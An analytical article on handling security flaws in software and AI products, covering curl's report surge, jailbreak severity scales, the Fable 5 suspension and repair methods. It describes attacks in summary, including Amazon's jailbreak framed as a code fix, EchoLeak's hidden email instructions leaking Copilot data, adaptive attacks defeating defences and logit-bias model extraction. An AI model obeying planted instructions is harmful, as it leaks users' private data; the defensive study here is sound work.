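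When curl reopened its form on HackerOne in March, the worthless reports had almost disappeared. But daniel.haxx.se's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) puts the volume of reports at about twice that of 2025. The maintainers confirmed 15% to 16% of them as vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024, and far more of the rest described real bugs.

The end of the bounty may not explain this change, because the AI tools were improving at the same time. Maintainers of Firefox, the Linux kernel, Python and many other projects told Stenberg that they had seen the same trend, though he had asked on social media, where people with a similar experience were most likely to answer. Curl's decision can't explain the trend in those other projects. The total number of reports rose after the payments ended, which suggests that many people will look for flaws without being paid when a tool does most of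 the searching.

Good reports turned out to be more of a burden than bad ones, because the work continues after the maintainer understands them. For each one, Stenberg has to verify the claim, judge its importance, write a patch, find out when the mistake entered the code, write an advisory and correspond with the finder. In late May, according to daniel.haxx.se's *curl up 2026 summary* (2026), more than one report was arriving every day. Halfway through the release cycle, twelve confirmed vulnerabilities were already waiting for the next release. Before 2025, the project had confirmed about one vulnerability a month.

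Every flaw that curl's maintainers had confirmed over the previous few years was of low or medium severity, and the last high-severity flaw dated from October 2023. Fixing these flaws improves curl, but the maintainers have to do most of the checking before they know that a report is minor.

AI tools are poor at telling vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs. When someone ran Anthropic's Mythos model on curl's code in May 2026, it listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". Curl's security team spent some hours on them and accepted one, of low severity. According to daniel.haxx.se, 36 of another 45 AI findings were ordinary bugs and only 11% were vulnerabilities. A typical AI-written report also now runs to hundreds of lines, which the maintainers have to read in case the important part is near the end.

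### Pausing, paying less and asking for proof

The curl project stopped handling most vulnerability reports for all of July 2026. daniel.haxx.se's *curl summer of bliss* (2026) announced that the project would neither accept nor read reports until 3 August, except for customers with paid support contracts. Curl is one of the organisations that assign CVE numbers, and daniel.haxx.se's *What the bliss taught us* (2026) recounts that the project was warned beforehand that these organisations must respond to some critical flaws within 72 hours. Stenberg replied that someone higher up in the CVE system could step in if necessary, but no one needed to.

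The maintainers rested and caught up on other work. They had feared that many reports would arrive when the form reopened, but Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*, counted seven in the first week, one of them a new vulnerability of low severity. Few reports came in the second week either, though one AI-written report was bad enough that he banned its sender. The pause seems to have done little harm, but a month without a known emergency is weak evidence that pauses are safe. Stenberg wrote that he didn't yet know whether attackers had gained anything. If someone had found a critical flaw on 2 July, their report could have gone unread for a month.

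GitHub chose to keep its programme open and change whom it rewards. GitHub (2026) explained in July that its queue was growing, and introduced two pay scales for reports made from 27 July:

| Severity | Public programme | Invited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) reports that GitHub cut public rewards by at least half at every level. Researchers can qualify for the VIP tier's higher rewards with one critical, two high, four medium or seven low-severity findings. GitHub also promises these researchers faster replies. Newcomers can submit up to four reports to establish a record on HackerOne before a limit applies.

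GitHub's new payment scale gives researchers a reason to send fewer and better reports, but a newcomer earns $10,000 for her first critical flaw, while an established researcher would get at least $30,000 for the same one. The newcomer might be tempted to sell it elsewhere. GitHub hasn't published figures on its queue of reports, so outsiders can't yet tell whether the new scale has shortened it.

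GitHub had earlier begun to require a working demonstration of real harm, which shifts some of the work from the staff to the finder, who knows the flaw better. Finders may use AI if they check the results themselves before sending them. Findings that pose little risk but lead to an improvement now earn branded gifts instead of money.

GitHub also rejects reports of prompt injection in material that a user chose to give an AI tool, on the grounds that the user decided to trust the material. This must leave fewer reports to check, but the reasoning is doubtful because people often ask an AI tool to examine a stranger's code before deciding whether to trust it.

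Such measures work best against careless reports. When most reports are valid, a stricter filter mainly delays repairs, and the project needs more people. Stenberg has asked companies that use curl to pay for support contracts so that the project can hire developers, but he doesn't expect much to change.

### When an AI developer reports flaws in other people's software

AI companies also report flaws they find in other organisations' software. OpenAI says in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) that its systems have found previously unknown flaws of this kind, and sets out how it will report them. Its policy covers flaws in open-source and commercial products, whether a person or an AI tool found them. OpenAI promises to validate its findings, contact the vendor privately and credit those involved where appropriate.

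OpenAI sets no standard deadline for disclosing flaws because it expects its models to find more of them, and more complicated ones, which may take longer to repair properly. It keeps the right to publish when it sees a public interest in doing so.

An overworked maintainer would probably welcome having no deadline. A company that can scan thousands of projects could otherwise set hundreds of 90-day deadlines at once, many of them for volunteers. But without a deadline, a vendor that could easily fix a flaw has less reason to hurry, and Stenberg has pointed out that attackers can find the same flaws with the same tools. OpenAI could ease the problem by sending a tested patch with each report, since its models can also write patches, and by holding reports of minor flaws until the maintainer has dealt with the serious ones.

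## Judging how serious a flaw is

Once staff have confirmed a report, they decide how urgent it is. For a code flaw, they usually start with a CVSS score, such as the sudo flaw's 9.3. They can also use CVSS for some flaws in AI products, but it works badly for jailbreaks. In June 2026 the industry still had no agreed alternative, and a dispute over one jailbreak took Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 off the market for almost three weeks.

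### What CVSS leaves out

In version 3.1 of CVSS, a flaw's severity score depends on eight factors. Four are about the attack: where the attacker has to be, whether success depends on conditions outside their control, what privileges they need, and whether a victim has to do something. The fifth is whether the damage spreads beyond the vulnerable component. The other three are how badly the attack harms confidentiality, integrity and availability.

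Staff could reasonably give two different CVSS scores to the flaw that let a planted sentence on a web page make the agent forward its user's email. The attacker can be anywhere on the internet and needs no privileges, the victim has to send the agent to the page, and the attack exposes private mail. If staff judge that the damage stays within one system, the formula gives 6.5, or "medium". But the attack worked in only 14 of 40 tries, and CVSS has no metric for success rates. Staff who treat the model's randomness as a condition outside the attacker's control would score the flaw 5.3. That is also medium, so the disagreement does little harm.

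Suppose a user with an ordinary account gets a chatbot to write a program for attacking a power company. The chatbot's own data and service are unharmed, so staff could answer "none" to all three questions about damage, and the formula then gives 0 whatever the other answers are. They could instead count the bypassed safeguard as a complete loss of integrity. That gives 6.5, the same score as if the chatbot had only sworn at the user.

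CVSS measures what an attack does to the system that contains the flaw. But a jailbreak mostly harms people outside that system, and how much it harms them depends on what the model can do and what the attacker could already do without the model.

Security specialists criticize CVSS even for ordinary software. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) points out that the basic score ignores whether anyone is exploiting a flaw and whether attackers can reach the affected machine. CISA has therefore stopped using these scores to set repair deadlines for US federal agencies and now uses SSVC, a decision procedure that takes such circumstances into account. Another system, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw in the next 30 days, but it relies on CVE entries and data on real attacks, and jailbreaks rarely have either.

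### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June 2026, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 went on general sale, with classifiers meant to keep customers from using the model's hacking skills. Anthropic says the US government, the UK's AISI, private firms and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards before launch, and that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

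Researchers at Amazon then got past them and had Fable 5 identify several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* reports that the researchers presented a security test as a request to fix code.

The US government learned of Amazon's report. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

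Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published that day, says the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic had seen a report that it believed prompted the order. It argued that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release new models.

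Anthropic tested this objection over the next two weeks. It says Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as Fable 5. At least eight models, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the code that exploited one of the flaws.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The company says that when the technique does get through, the answer may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the customer gets a notice and an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than the old one.

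On 26 June the government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and customers got the model back the next day.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, confirmed the outcome, writing that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to the Miami Herald. By Anthropic's account, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of Lutnick's department, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Resilient Cyber says that CAISI also verified the 99% figure, but this isn't in Anthropic's announcement. The announcement also doesn't give the number of tries or say how far the testers varied the wording. Anthropic also did the comparison with weaker models itself, and the announcement mentions no outside check.

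If the comparison is right, Amazon's demonstration gave attackers nothing new. Techzine agreed that the jailbreak was minor at most, though it admitted knowing few of the details. A statement that appears to be Amazon's, reposted by HKU SPACE AI Hub as *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, says such safeguards mainly aim to keep "deep vulnerability research" from adversaries, and finding simple flaws hardly counts as such research.

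The government still had some reason to worry, because a flaw in Fable 5's safeguards could matter more than the same flaw in a weaker model's. Anyone who fully bypassed them could use the skills of Mythos 5. Anthropic replies that its classifiers deliberately block some probably harmless requests close to the dangerous ones, as a safety margin, and that Amazon's technique only got requests within this margin through. The best way to check this would be to try the same technique on much harder tasks. Anthropic says the technique exposed no skills unique to Mythos, but the only check it describes is the comparison with what Amazon had found.

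### A separate claim by "Pliny"

A jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator also claimed in a public post to have broken Fable 5, using disguised text and fiction among other methods. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the post did not show a jailbreak of the model's safety systems. In Anthropic's view, Pliny had got the model to continue after it refused, which is possible with nearly all language models, but had not disabled the separate classifiers that guard against the most dangerous uses. The spokesperson said a true jailbreak would have to give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack.

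This is a very strict standard for what counts as a jailbreak. If Pliny got help that the model's refusal training was meant to prevent, that was a jailbreak in the usual sense, even if the help was trivial. The post also seems unrelated to the suspension. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak, and traces the order to Amazon's report.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

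In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) runs from CJS-0, "informational", through low, medium and high to CJS-4, "critical". Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating depends on four criteria:

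| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker could do as much with existing tools | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
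| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Staff score capability gain first, from 0 to 4. If the score is 0, they stop and rate the jailbreak CJS-0. Otherwise they add up the four scores, and the total gives a provisional level. They can raise this level but can't lower it. They may raise it if the jailbreak has produced something very dangerous, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix will be ready soon, or if the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another open finding.

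Capability gain depends on how useful the output is to someone who knows hacking, while ease of weaponisation depends on how much skill with language models the attacker needs. Suppose a jailbroken model lists 50 flaws in a program, but just two are real and it takes an expert to identify them. The capability gain is lower than if the model had listed only those two, because the attacker still needs that expertise.

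Adding the scores lets a high score on one criterion make up for a low score on another. Suppose all four criteria run from 0 to 4. A public, effortless jailbreak that gives slight help with a few tasks might score 1 + 1 + 4 + 4 = 10. A secret, difficult one that gives expert help with almost any attack might score 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 10. Both would get the same provisional level, although the second could do far more damage. Staff could raise the second jailbreak's rating, but the rules don't require them to.

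The discoverability score also falls if the finder keeps the jailbreak secret. This makes sense for a company deciding what to fix immediately. But an attacker may find the same jailbreak independently, and the company might not know until the attacks begin.

Anthropic says it will use the scale to decide how fast to respond. For the most severe class, it promises to start adding temporary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. Its example of this class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. Anthropic sets no deadlines for less severe jailbreaks.

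### The same answer in 2021 and today

Log4j is a free component that many Java programs use to record events. In December 2021 the public learned of Log4Shell, a flaw that let attackers run their own code on servers using Log4j. Anthropic uses Log4Shell to show how a CJS rating changes over time.

If someone had jailbroken a model into finding Log4Shell in December 2021, and no other tool could have found it then, the capability gain would have been large. A jailbreak that worked only on this flaw would have scored 0 for breadth, but staff could still have raised its rating because Log4Shell was a new critical flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that finds Log4Shell today has a capability gain of 0 because every scanner already detects the flaw, so scoring stops there and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

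Anthropic's other examples are easier to rate. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic rates a public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour for many kinds of attack as CJS-4, and an SQL injection example copied from common tutorials as CJS-0.

Amazon's finding would probably also be rated CJS-0, the lowest rating, because the jailbreak added no capability if every model Anthropic tested could do the same work. Anthropic drafted the scale after this same jailbreak caused the suspension. The scale could still be right, and Amazon is helping to write it, but the low rating is a good reason to have someone else check Anthropic's comparison of the models.

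### Choosing what to compare with

A rating that depends on existing tools goes out of date as the tools improve. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) makes the general point that a capability that is advanced today may become commonplace defensive practice. A jailbreak could drop from critical to informational, even if nobody fixed it, because other companies had released equally capable models. A CJS rating therefore needs a date and a list of the tools staff used for comparison.

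Deciding which tools belong on that list is harder. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) calls the choice of baseline an open question. Anthropic's draft lists scanners, public collections of attack code and weaker AI models, but doesn't specify whether a rival's jailbroken model counts.

This matters because some models are cheap to jailbreak. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes a test by FAR.AI, the non-profit that Gleave runs. It put four models through identical conditions to find out what an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. (GPT-5.6 Sol isn't unbreakable, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a universal jailbreak that got it to help with cyberattacks.)

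If the comparison includes rivals' jailbroken models, one company's poor safeguards lower the ratings of everyone else's jailbreaks. Two companies whose models had the same weakness could cite each other, and both would score 0. Anthropic could avoid this by comparing only with what other models do without a jailbreak, as it did in its statement on 12 June. But a criminal with $300 to spend doesn't care whether help comes from a jailbreak, so this rule would exaggerate how much a new one adds. Companies could publish both comparisons, using the one that includes jailbroken models to decide what to repair urgently and the one that excludes them to judge whether their own safeguards are good enough.

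If the score never changed, a jailbreak that finds a flaw from 2021 would look as serious as one that finds a flaw nobody knows about.

### Novices, biology and agents

Capability gain mainly measures whether a jailbreak helps experts. A jailbreak that helps only novices scores lower, even if it lets thousands of people attempt attacks they could not have managed before. According to Mitchell, the framework also treats a large saving in expertise, time or resources as severe, which would cover some of these cases. Companies could still disagree about how to weigh helping many novices against helping one expert work faster.

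The scale is only for hacking, and adapting it to biology would require a different way of checking answers as well as new examples. When a model writes attack code, staff can run it on a test machine to see whether it works. They can't safely check instructions for a dangerous pathogen that way, so specialists have to judge whether the answer is accurate and detailed enough.

The Log4Shell argument also works less well in biology. Once a software flaw is public, companies can patch it and scan for it, so the danger tends to fall along with the capability gain. But if instructions for making a biological weapon spread online, a jailbreak that repeats them offers no gain, while the weapon remains just as dangerous. A capability gain score of zero would be correct, but officials might misread it as meaning that the subject was safe.

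Agents cause a different problem, because none of the four CJS criteria covers what the model has access to. Resilient Cyber contrasts a customer service chatbot with a model that can act on a company's production systems on its own. The same jailbreak could be harmless in the first and disastrous in the second. A planted sentence that makes an agent forward private email might score 0 for capability gain, because the attacker hasn't learned anything about hacking. CVSS suits that flaw better, since it at least accounts for stolen data. A company that sells agents may need to use both scales.

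### Other scales

After Anthropic published its draft, the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework, which is strikingly similar to Anthropic's, according to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The Forum's framework scores a jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of four criteria (capability gain, scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery) and combines the scores into a rating from low to critical. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then.

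The Forum makes capability gain both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. This should prevent the tie in the example above, because a jailbreak that gives only slight help couldn't get a high rating just by being public and easy. A jailbreak gets the top score for capability gain if it makes a model about as capable in cyberattacks as the model would be without safeguards. The Forum says ordinary policies and security ratings should deal with a jailbreak that scores zero, which may still be harmful. Kumari's *Explained* describes its subject as cybersecurity safeguards, so it doesn't fill the gap in biology.

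0DIN, which pays researchers for jailbreaks, sets out a score from 0 to 10 in its *Jailbreak Evaluation*. The score depends on how many vendors and models a technique affects, how easily an attacker can adapt it to other requests, and how faithfully the output delivers what the attacker wanted. Unlike CJS, it gives credit for affecting more vendors. Under CJS, a jailbreak that works on five companies' models gets the same breadth score as one that works on a single company's.

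0DIN tests the output with an automated checklist and, for at least some topics, accepts a submission if it scores 70% or more. The checklist is fast and the same for everyone, but a fluent answer that uses the right terms might pass even if its chemistry is wrong. 0DIN's *JEF Framework Expansion* reports that the checks originally covered four subjects, including nerve agents and the text of Harry Potter, and now cover seven.

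| Scale | Range | What raises the score | Does it allow for what attackers can already do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVSS | 0 to 10 | Easy attacks that badly damage the vulnerable system | No |
| CJS | Levels 0 to 4 | New, broad help with hacking that is easy to get and use | Yes |
| Frontier Model Forum | Low to critical | Much the same as CJS, with more weight on capability gain | Yes |
| 0DIN | 0 to 10 | Techniques that affect many models, adapt to many requests and give full answers | No |

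OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security risks, is also working on a scoring system, AIVSS. It covers AI flaws more broadly and starts with the risks of agents. Resilient Cyber argues that a shared jailbreak scale would fit best within AIVSS, though its writer is a founding member of the project.

### Companies that grade themselves

A shared scale doesn't determine who applies it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers grade jailbreaks in their own products, often by private rules, so a finding one company treats as top severity "might barely raise an eyebrow with another". They argue that developers also have a motive to understate severity, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Anthropic reserves the right to judge submissions to its biology bounty by its "sole criteria and discretion", using an internal rubric.

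Companies do have a motive to underrate flaws, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't measure how often they act on it. Finders have the opposite motive, since a severe jailbreak earns more money and attention than a minor one. Developers are often the only people who can run the model without its safeguards and search the logs for earlier attacks. An outsider who can do neither can easily get a rating wrong.

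CJS would reduce the secrecy, because a finder could see the criteria and dispute a particular score. It would do less about the motive, because the company still chooses the scores, even though it can't lower the total once it has added them up. A zero for capability gain ends the assessment, and the company may itself have run the comparison with other models that the zero is based on, as Anthropic did with Amazon's finding.

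Barton-Cooper and Gleave welcome the CJS draft and want other companies to join and extend the work to other catastrophic risks. They ask developers to publish rules detailed enough for a specialist to apply, and to let finders appeal to an independent expert. In biology the expert would probably have to work in confidence, because a full list of what makes an answer dangerous could help an attacker. A company could overrule the expert only if its leadership approved, and the decision would be counted in published statistics. If a company hears only two or three appeals a year, readers would learn little from those statistics unless the company also published its reasons.

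## Repairing a flaw in an AI system

Once staff know how serious a flaw is, they choose how to repair it, and they often need more than one fix. For the agent that forwarded its user's email after reading a planted sentence on a web page, the company could block that sentence within hours, add a confirmation step before the agent sends mail within a few days, and train its next model to resist planted instructions.

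*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) sorts defences by where they act, from the training data to a final check on the finished answer. A company fixing a reported flaw cares more about speed, so this table lists the fastest repairs first. The repair times are rough estimates because companies rarely publish them.

| Repair | What it changes | Time | What it misses | Cost to ordinary users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
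| Blocking accounts | Who can use the product | Minutes to hours | Anyone else who knows the method, and attackers with new accounts | Some innocent people lose access |
| Filtering a pattern | Which inputs reach the model | Hours | The same attack in other words | Refusals of harmless text that fits the pattern |
| Changing the system prompt | The model's standing instructions | Hours to days | Attacks written to get around the new instruction | Refusals on nearby topics |
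| Updating a classifier | What the screening model blocks | Days to weeks | Methods unlike its training examples | Refusals close to the forbidden subject |
| Removing a tool or permission | What the system can do | Days to months | Harm that needs no tool, such as bad advice | Few refusals, but everyone loses the feature |
| Redesigning the system | How the parts fit together | Weeks to months | Flaws in the new design | Depends on the design |
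| Retraining the model | The weights | Weeks to months | Attacks unlike those in the training | More refusals, or worse answers elsewhere |

### Accounts, filters and instructions

Blocking an account leaves the flaw in place, but it can stop someone who is still developing an attack. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes several months in which AISI's experts attacked the company's safeguards against biological misuse. Towards the end, they needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and their attempts set off many moderation flags. They could continue only because OpenAI had turned off account bans for them.

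A ban is less effective against someone who copies a finished jailbreak from a public post, since one successful request may not trigger any flags. Bans can also affect honest researchers, and a determined user can get around them, as the researcher Midjourney banned twice did.

A pattern filter blocks text that matches a fixed description, such as a particular phrase. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) had a language model write such filters from examples of jailbreaks. After one example of each kind of jailbreak, the filters cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind more than fifteenfold, but they did much worse against altered versions of those attacks.

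Changing the system prompt is almost as quick, but the evidence that it works is poor. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) tested two ways of wording prompts meant to make a model ignore planted instructions. One marks the text that the model should trust, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. Ready-made attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time. A program that could revise its attacks after seeing the results succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences.

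A third prompt, optimised to stop jailbreaks, failed against 96% to 98% of such attacks. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with these prompts and the kinds that worked without them. A new line in the system prompt may still be worth adding on the day a report arrives, but the company shouldn't treat the flaw as fixed because of it.

### Turning a few jailbreaks into training data

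A classifier learns from examples, but a report may contain only one or two, so Peng and colleagues had a language model write more examples. They call this step jailbreak proliferation.

In the homework tutor example, the developer gives a language model the pupil's request for a play with an essay in it. The model summarises the trick and then writes hundreds of new requests that use it to get other essays. Staff mix these with harmless requests, including some from pupils who really want a play, and train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. They then set its threshold, the score above which it blocks a request. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more honest requests.

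Peng and colleagues used six known kinds of jailbreak against GPT-4o and two small open models. They gave the defence one successful example of each kind, and had a language model make 1,000 attempts at writing similar ones. They then trained a classifier that reads each request before the main model does. It cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kinds by an average of 99.6%, and that of altered versions it had not been trained on by 93.6%.

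Most of the benefit came from the generated examples. Across the two tests, about 12% of attacks still got through without them, and only about 1.3% did with them. Using a more capable model to write the examples also helped, though less consistently. Without extra examples, an instruction added to each request worked better than the classifier, but adding examples hardly improved the instruction's results.

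The trained classifier refused only slightly more harmless requests than before. This result slightly overstates how well it would perform in use, because the harmless requests in the test came from the same collection as those in its training. A company whose customers ask about unusual subjects might see more refusals.

The experiment supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave's claim that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of jailbreaks, at least for methods already known in 2024. But the researchers chose the altered versions themselves, whereas a real attacker can watch what the repaired classifier blocks and adjust. Somebody also has to notice the first jailbreak, through a report or monitoring. Peng and colleagues warn that a quick response may not be enough when a single answer could do great harm. A developer can tolerate missing a few fraudulent emails while it trains a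 classifier, but not a recipe for a weapon.

### Classifiers and attackers who adapt

Anthropic uses generated examples on a larger scale. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes how Anthropic's staff write rules for what is forbidden and what is allowed, and a model generates training data from them. When a new threat appears, staff can change the rules and generate more data. After Amazon's report on Fable 5, Anthropic had a new classifier ready in under three weeks.

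More training data doesn't help if a classifier isn't given the text it needs to recognize an attack. Anthropic's first system used one classifier for the request and another for the answer, and attackers found ways to make the request and the answer each look harmless on their own. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads the answer together with the request as the model writes it.

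This took about 50% more computing than the old pair, so the team added a cheap check in front. A linear probe calculates a weighted sum of numbers that the main model has already produced while writing, which costs almost nothing. In training, the team averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time, so that one odd word wouldn't condemn a harmless answer. In the final system, only exchanges that look suspicious to the probe, about 5.5% of the traffic, go to a full classifier. The system then combines the two:

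final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Cunningham and colleagues paid people to attack each version by trying to get answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as serious if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Computing cost (old system = 100) | Share of real traffic refused |
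|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Single classifier with a cheaper first stage | 5 | 569,000 | 28 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computing is large and credible. The gain in security is less certain because testers found so few serious jailbreaks. If the final system had been no better than the oldest one, there would still have been about a 12% chance of testers finding at most one serious jailbreak in 198,000 attempts. The versions also protected different models, and the team changed the questions and the bounty rules between tests. Experts working outside the bounty found universal jailbreaks for the third version, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

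The final system refuses 0.05% of requests, or 500 in a million. Cunningham and colleagues compare this with 3,800 in a million for the system that Anthropic described in 2025, but their own version of that older design refused only 730. All these figures include correct refusals, so the number of harmless requests refused must be lower. The probe on its own flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the full classifiers did, so a biologist is likely to be refused more often than someone planning a holiday.

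Some attackers are also stronger than human testers with limited time. Nasr and colleagues tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally been reported to stop almost all attacks. Attackers who adapted to each defence got past most of them more than 90% of the time. The team also ran a contest with over 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario where a fixed set of old attacks had failed.

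Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and tested each defence by itself, so a product that combines several may resist attacks better. But *DoubtProbe* (2026) points out that classifiers trained on known attacks cover only those their makers have collected, while people keep inventing new attacks. Adding more classifiers of the same kind won't remove that limit.

In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. In May, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that a well-resourced attacker could still evade Anthropic's deployed classifiers with little loss in the model's abilities. The January results therefore apply to people attacking by hand for some tens of hours, not to someone with a good automated search. Such a search probably has to send many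 requests that the classifiers block, which gives the company a chance to close the account before the search succeeds.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025 the security firm Aim Security found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read its user's mail and files. An outsider could steal a company's private data by sending an employee an email with hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about a work matter, Copilot could retrieve the email along with real documents, follow the instructions, and leak what it had retrieved, without the employee clicking on anything.

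*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains that Microsoft had three safeguards that should have stopped Aim's attack: a classifier for planted instructions, a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a list of websites that the application was allowed to contact. The attack got past all of them. The link filter recognised links written in one format but not in another, which is the usual weakness of pattern filters.

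Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft privately. According to public accounts, Microsoft made partial repairs in April. In May it applied a full fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Aim and Microsoft published their accounts of the flaw, numbered CVE-2025-32711, on 11 June. The repair took about four months, longer than the usual 90 days. Microsoft said it had no evidence of attacks on customers.

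Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3, or critical, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database listed it as 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

Microsoft's changes limited what Copilot can read. Reddy and Gujral say that it now strips certain links and images from outside messages before the model reads them. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep Copilot from using outside email in some situations. A manager who turns on such an option and asks for the latest news on a project may get an answer that omits the client's email. *Trust No AI* (2024) reports that Amazon also removed a feature from Q, its assistant for businesses, closing a data leak by no longer displaying links in the assistant's answers.

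None of this makes a model less likely to follow planted instructions. Companies have been blocking the routes for extracting data one at a time, and related flaws keep turning up. In July 2024, six months before Aim found EchoLeak, Microsoft fixed a Copilot flaw that a researcher had found that February. That attack also began with an email, but the victim had to click on a link. In June 2025 OpenAI received a report of ShadowLeak, which used an email to extract private data through ChatGPT's Deep Research agent, and it fixed the flaw in early August.

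### A leak in the programming interface

Removing a feature is harder when customers have built programs on it. In 2023, OpenAI's and Google's APIs could return log-probabilities, which show how likely the leading candidates for the next token were. They also let programmers set a logit bias, which makes chosen tokens more or less likely and can be used, for example, to limit a model's answer to "yes" or "no".

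*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that these features leaked part of the model. A language model's last layer turns a few thousand internal numbers into a score for every token in its vocabulary, about 100,000 in GPT-4's case. Because the scores are all computed from this much shorter list of numbers, they follow regular patterns. With enough scores, the researchers could work out the length of the shorter list and then reconstruct the layer, up to a mathematical transformation.

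The researchers extracted the layer from two older OpenAI models for less than $20. For GPT-3.5, they measured only the layer's width and estimated that extracting the rest would cost up to a few thousand dollars. They saw no obvious way to extract anything beyond that layer, and no immediate practical use for it. Still, nobody had extracted such exact information from a commercial language model before.

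The researchers got OpenAI's permission before running the attack on its models, and OpenAI confirmed that their figures were right. The researchers deleted the data and left GPT-3.5's width out of the paper. In December 2023 they warned every service they knew to be vulnerable, and several that weren't, in case someone found a variant of the attack. Another team discovered the same flaw independently at about that time.

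Carlini and colleagues listed several possible repairs, and most would have made the service worse or slower:

- Dropping logit bias would have prevented the attack, but also broken honest programs that used it.
- A list of forbidden tokens would have replaced only some of what logit bias did.
- Random noise in the scores would have made them less useful to everyone.
- A cap on logit-bias requests for each prompt would have required a shared record of all users' requests, which is a privacy risk.
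- An extra layer at the end of the model would have been inefficient to run.

Google and OpenAI restricted requests that use log-probabilities and logit bias together. According to the researchers' blog post *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google acted after the standard 90 days and OpenAI on 3 March 2024. Using both features had made the attack about ten times cheaper, so the restriction made it much more expensive but still possible. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so it had nothing to repair.

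In *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues later showed that 20 of the remaining log-probabilities from a single request still reveal the numerical precision a model uses. This information is much less sensitive, and a company could reasonably decide to accept the leak.

### Flaws found by government testers

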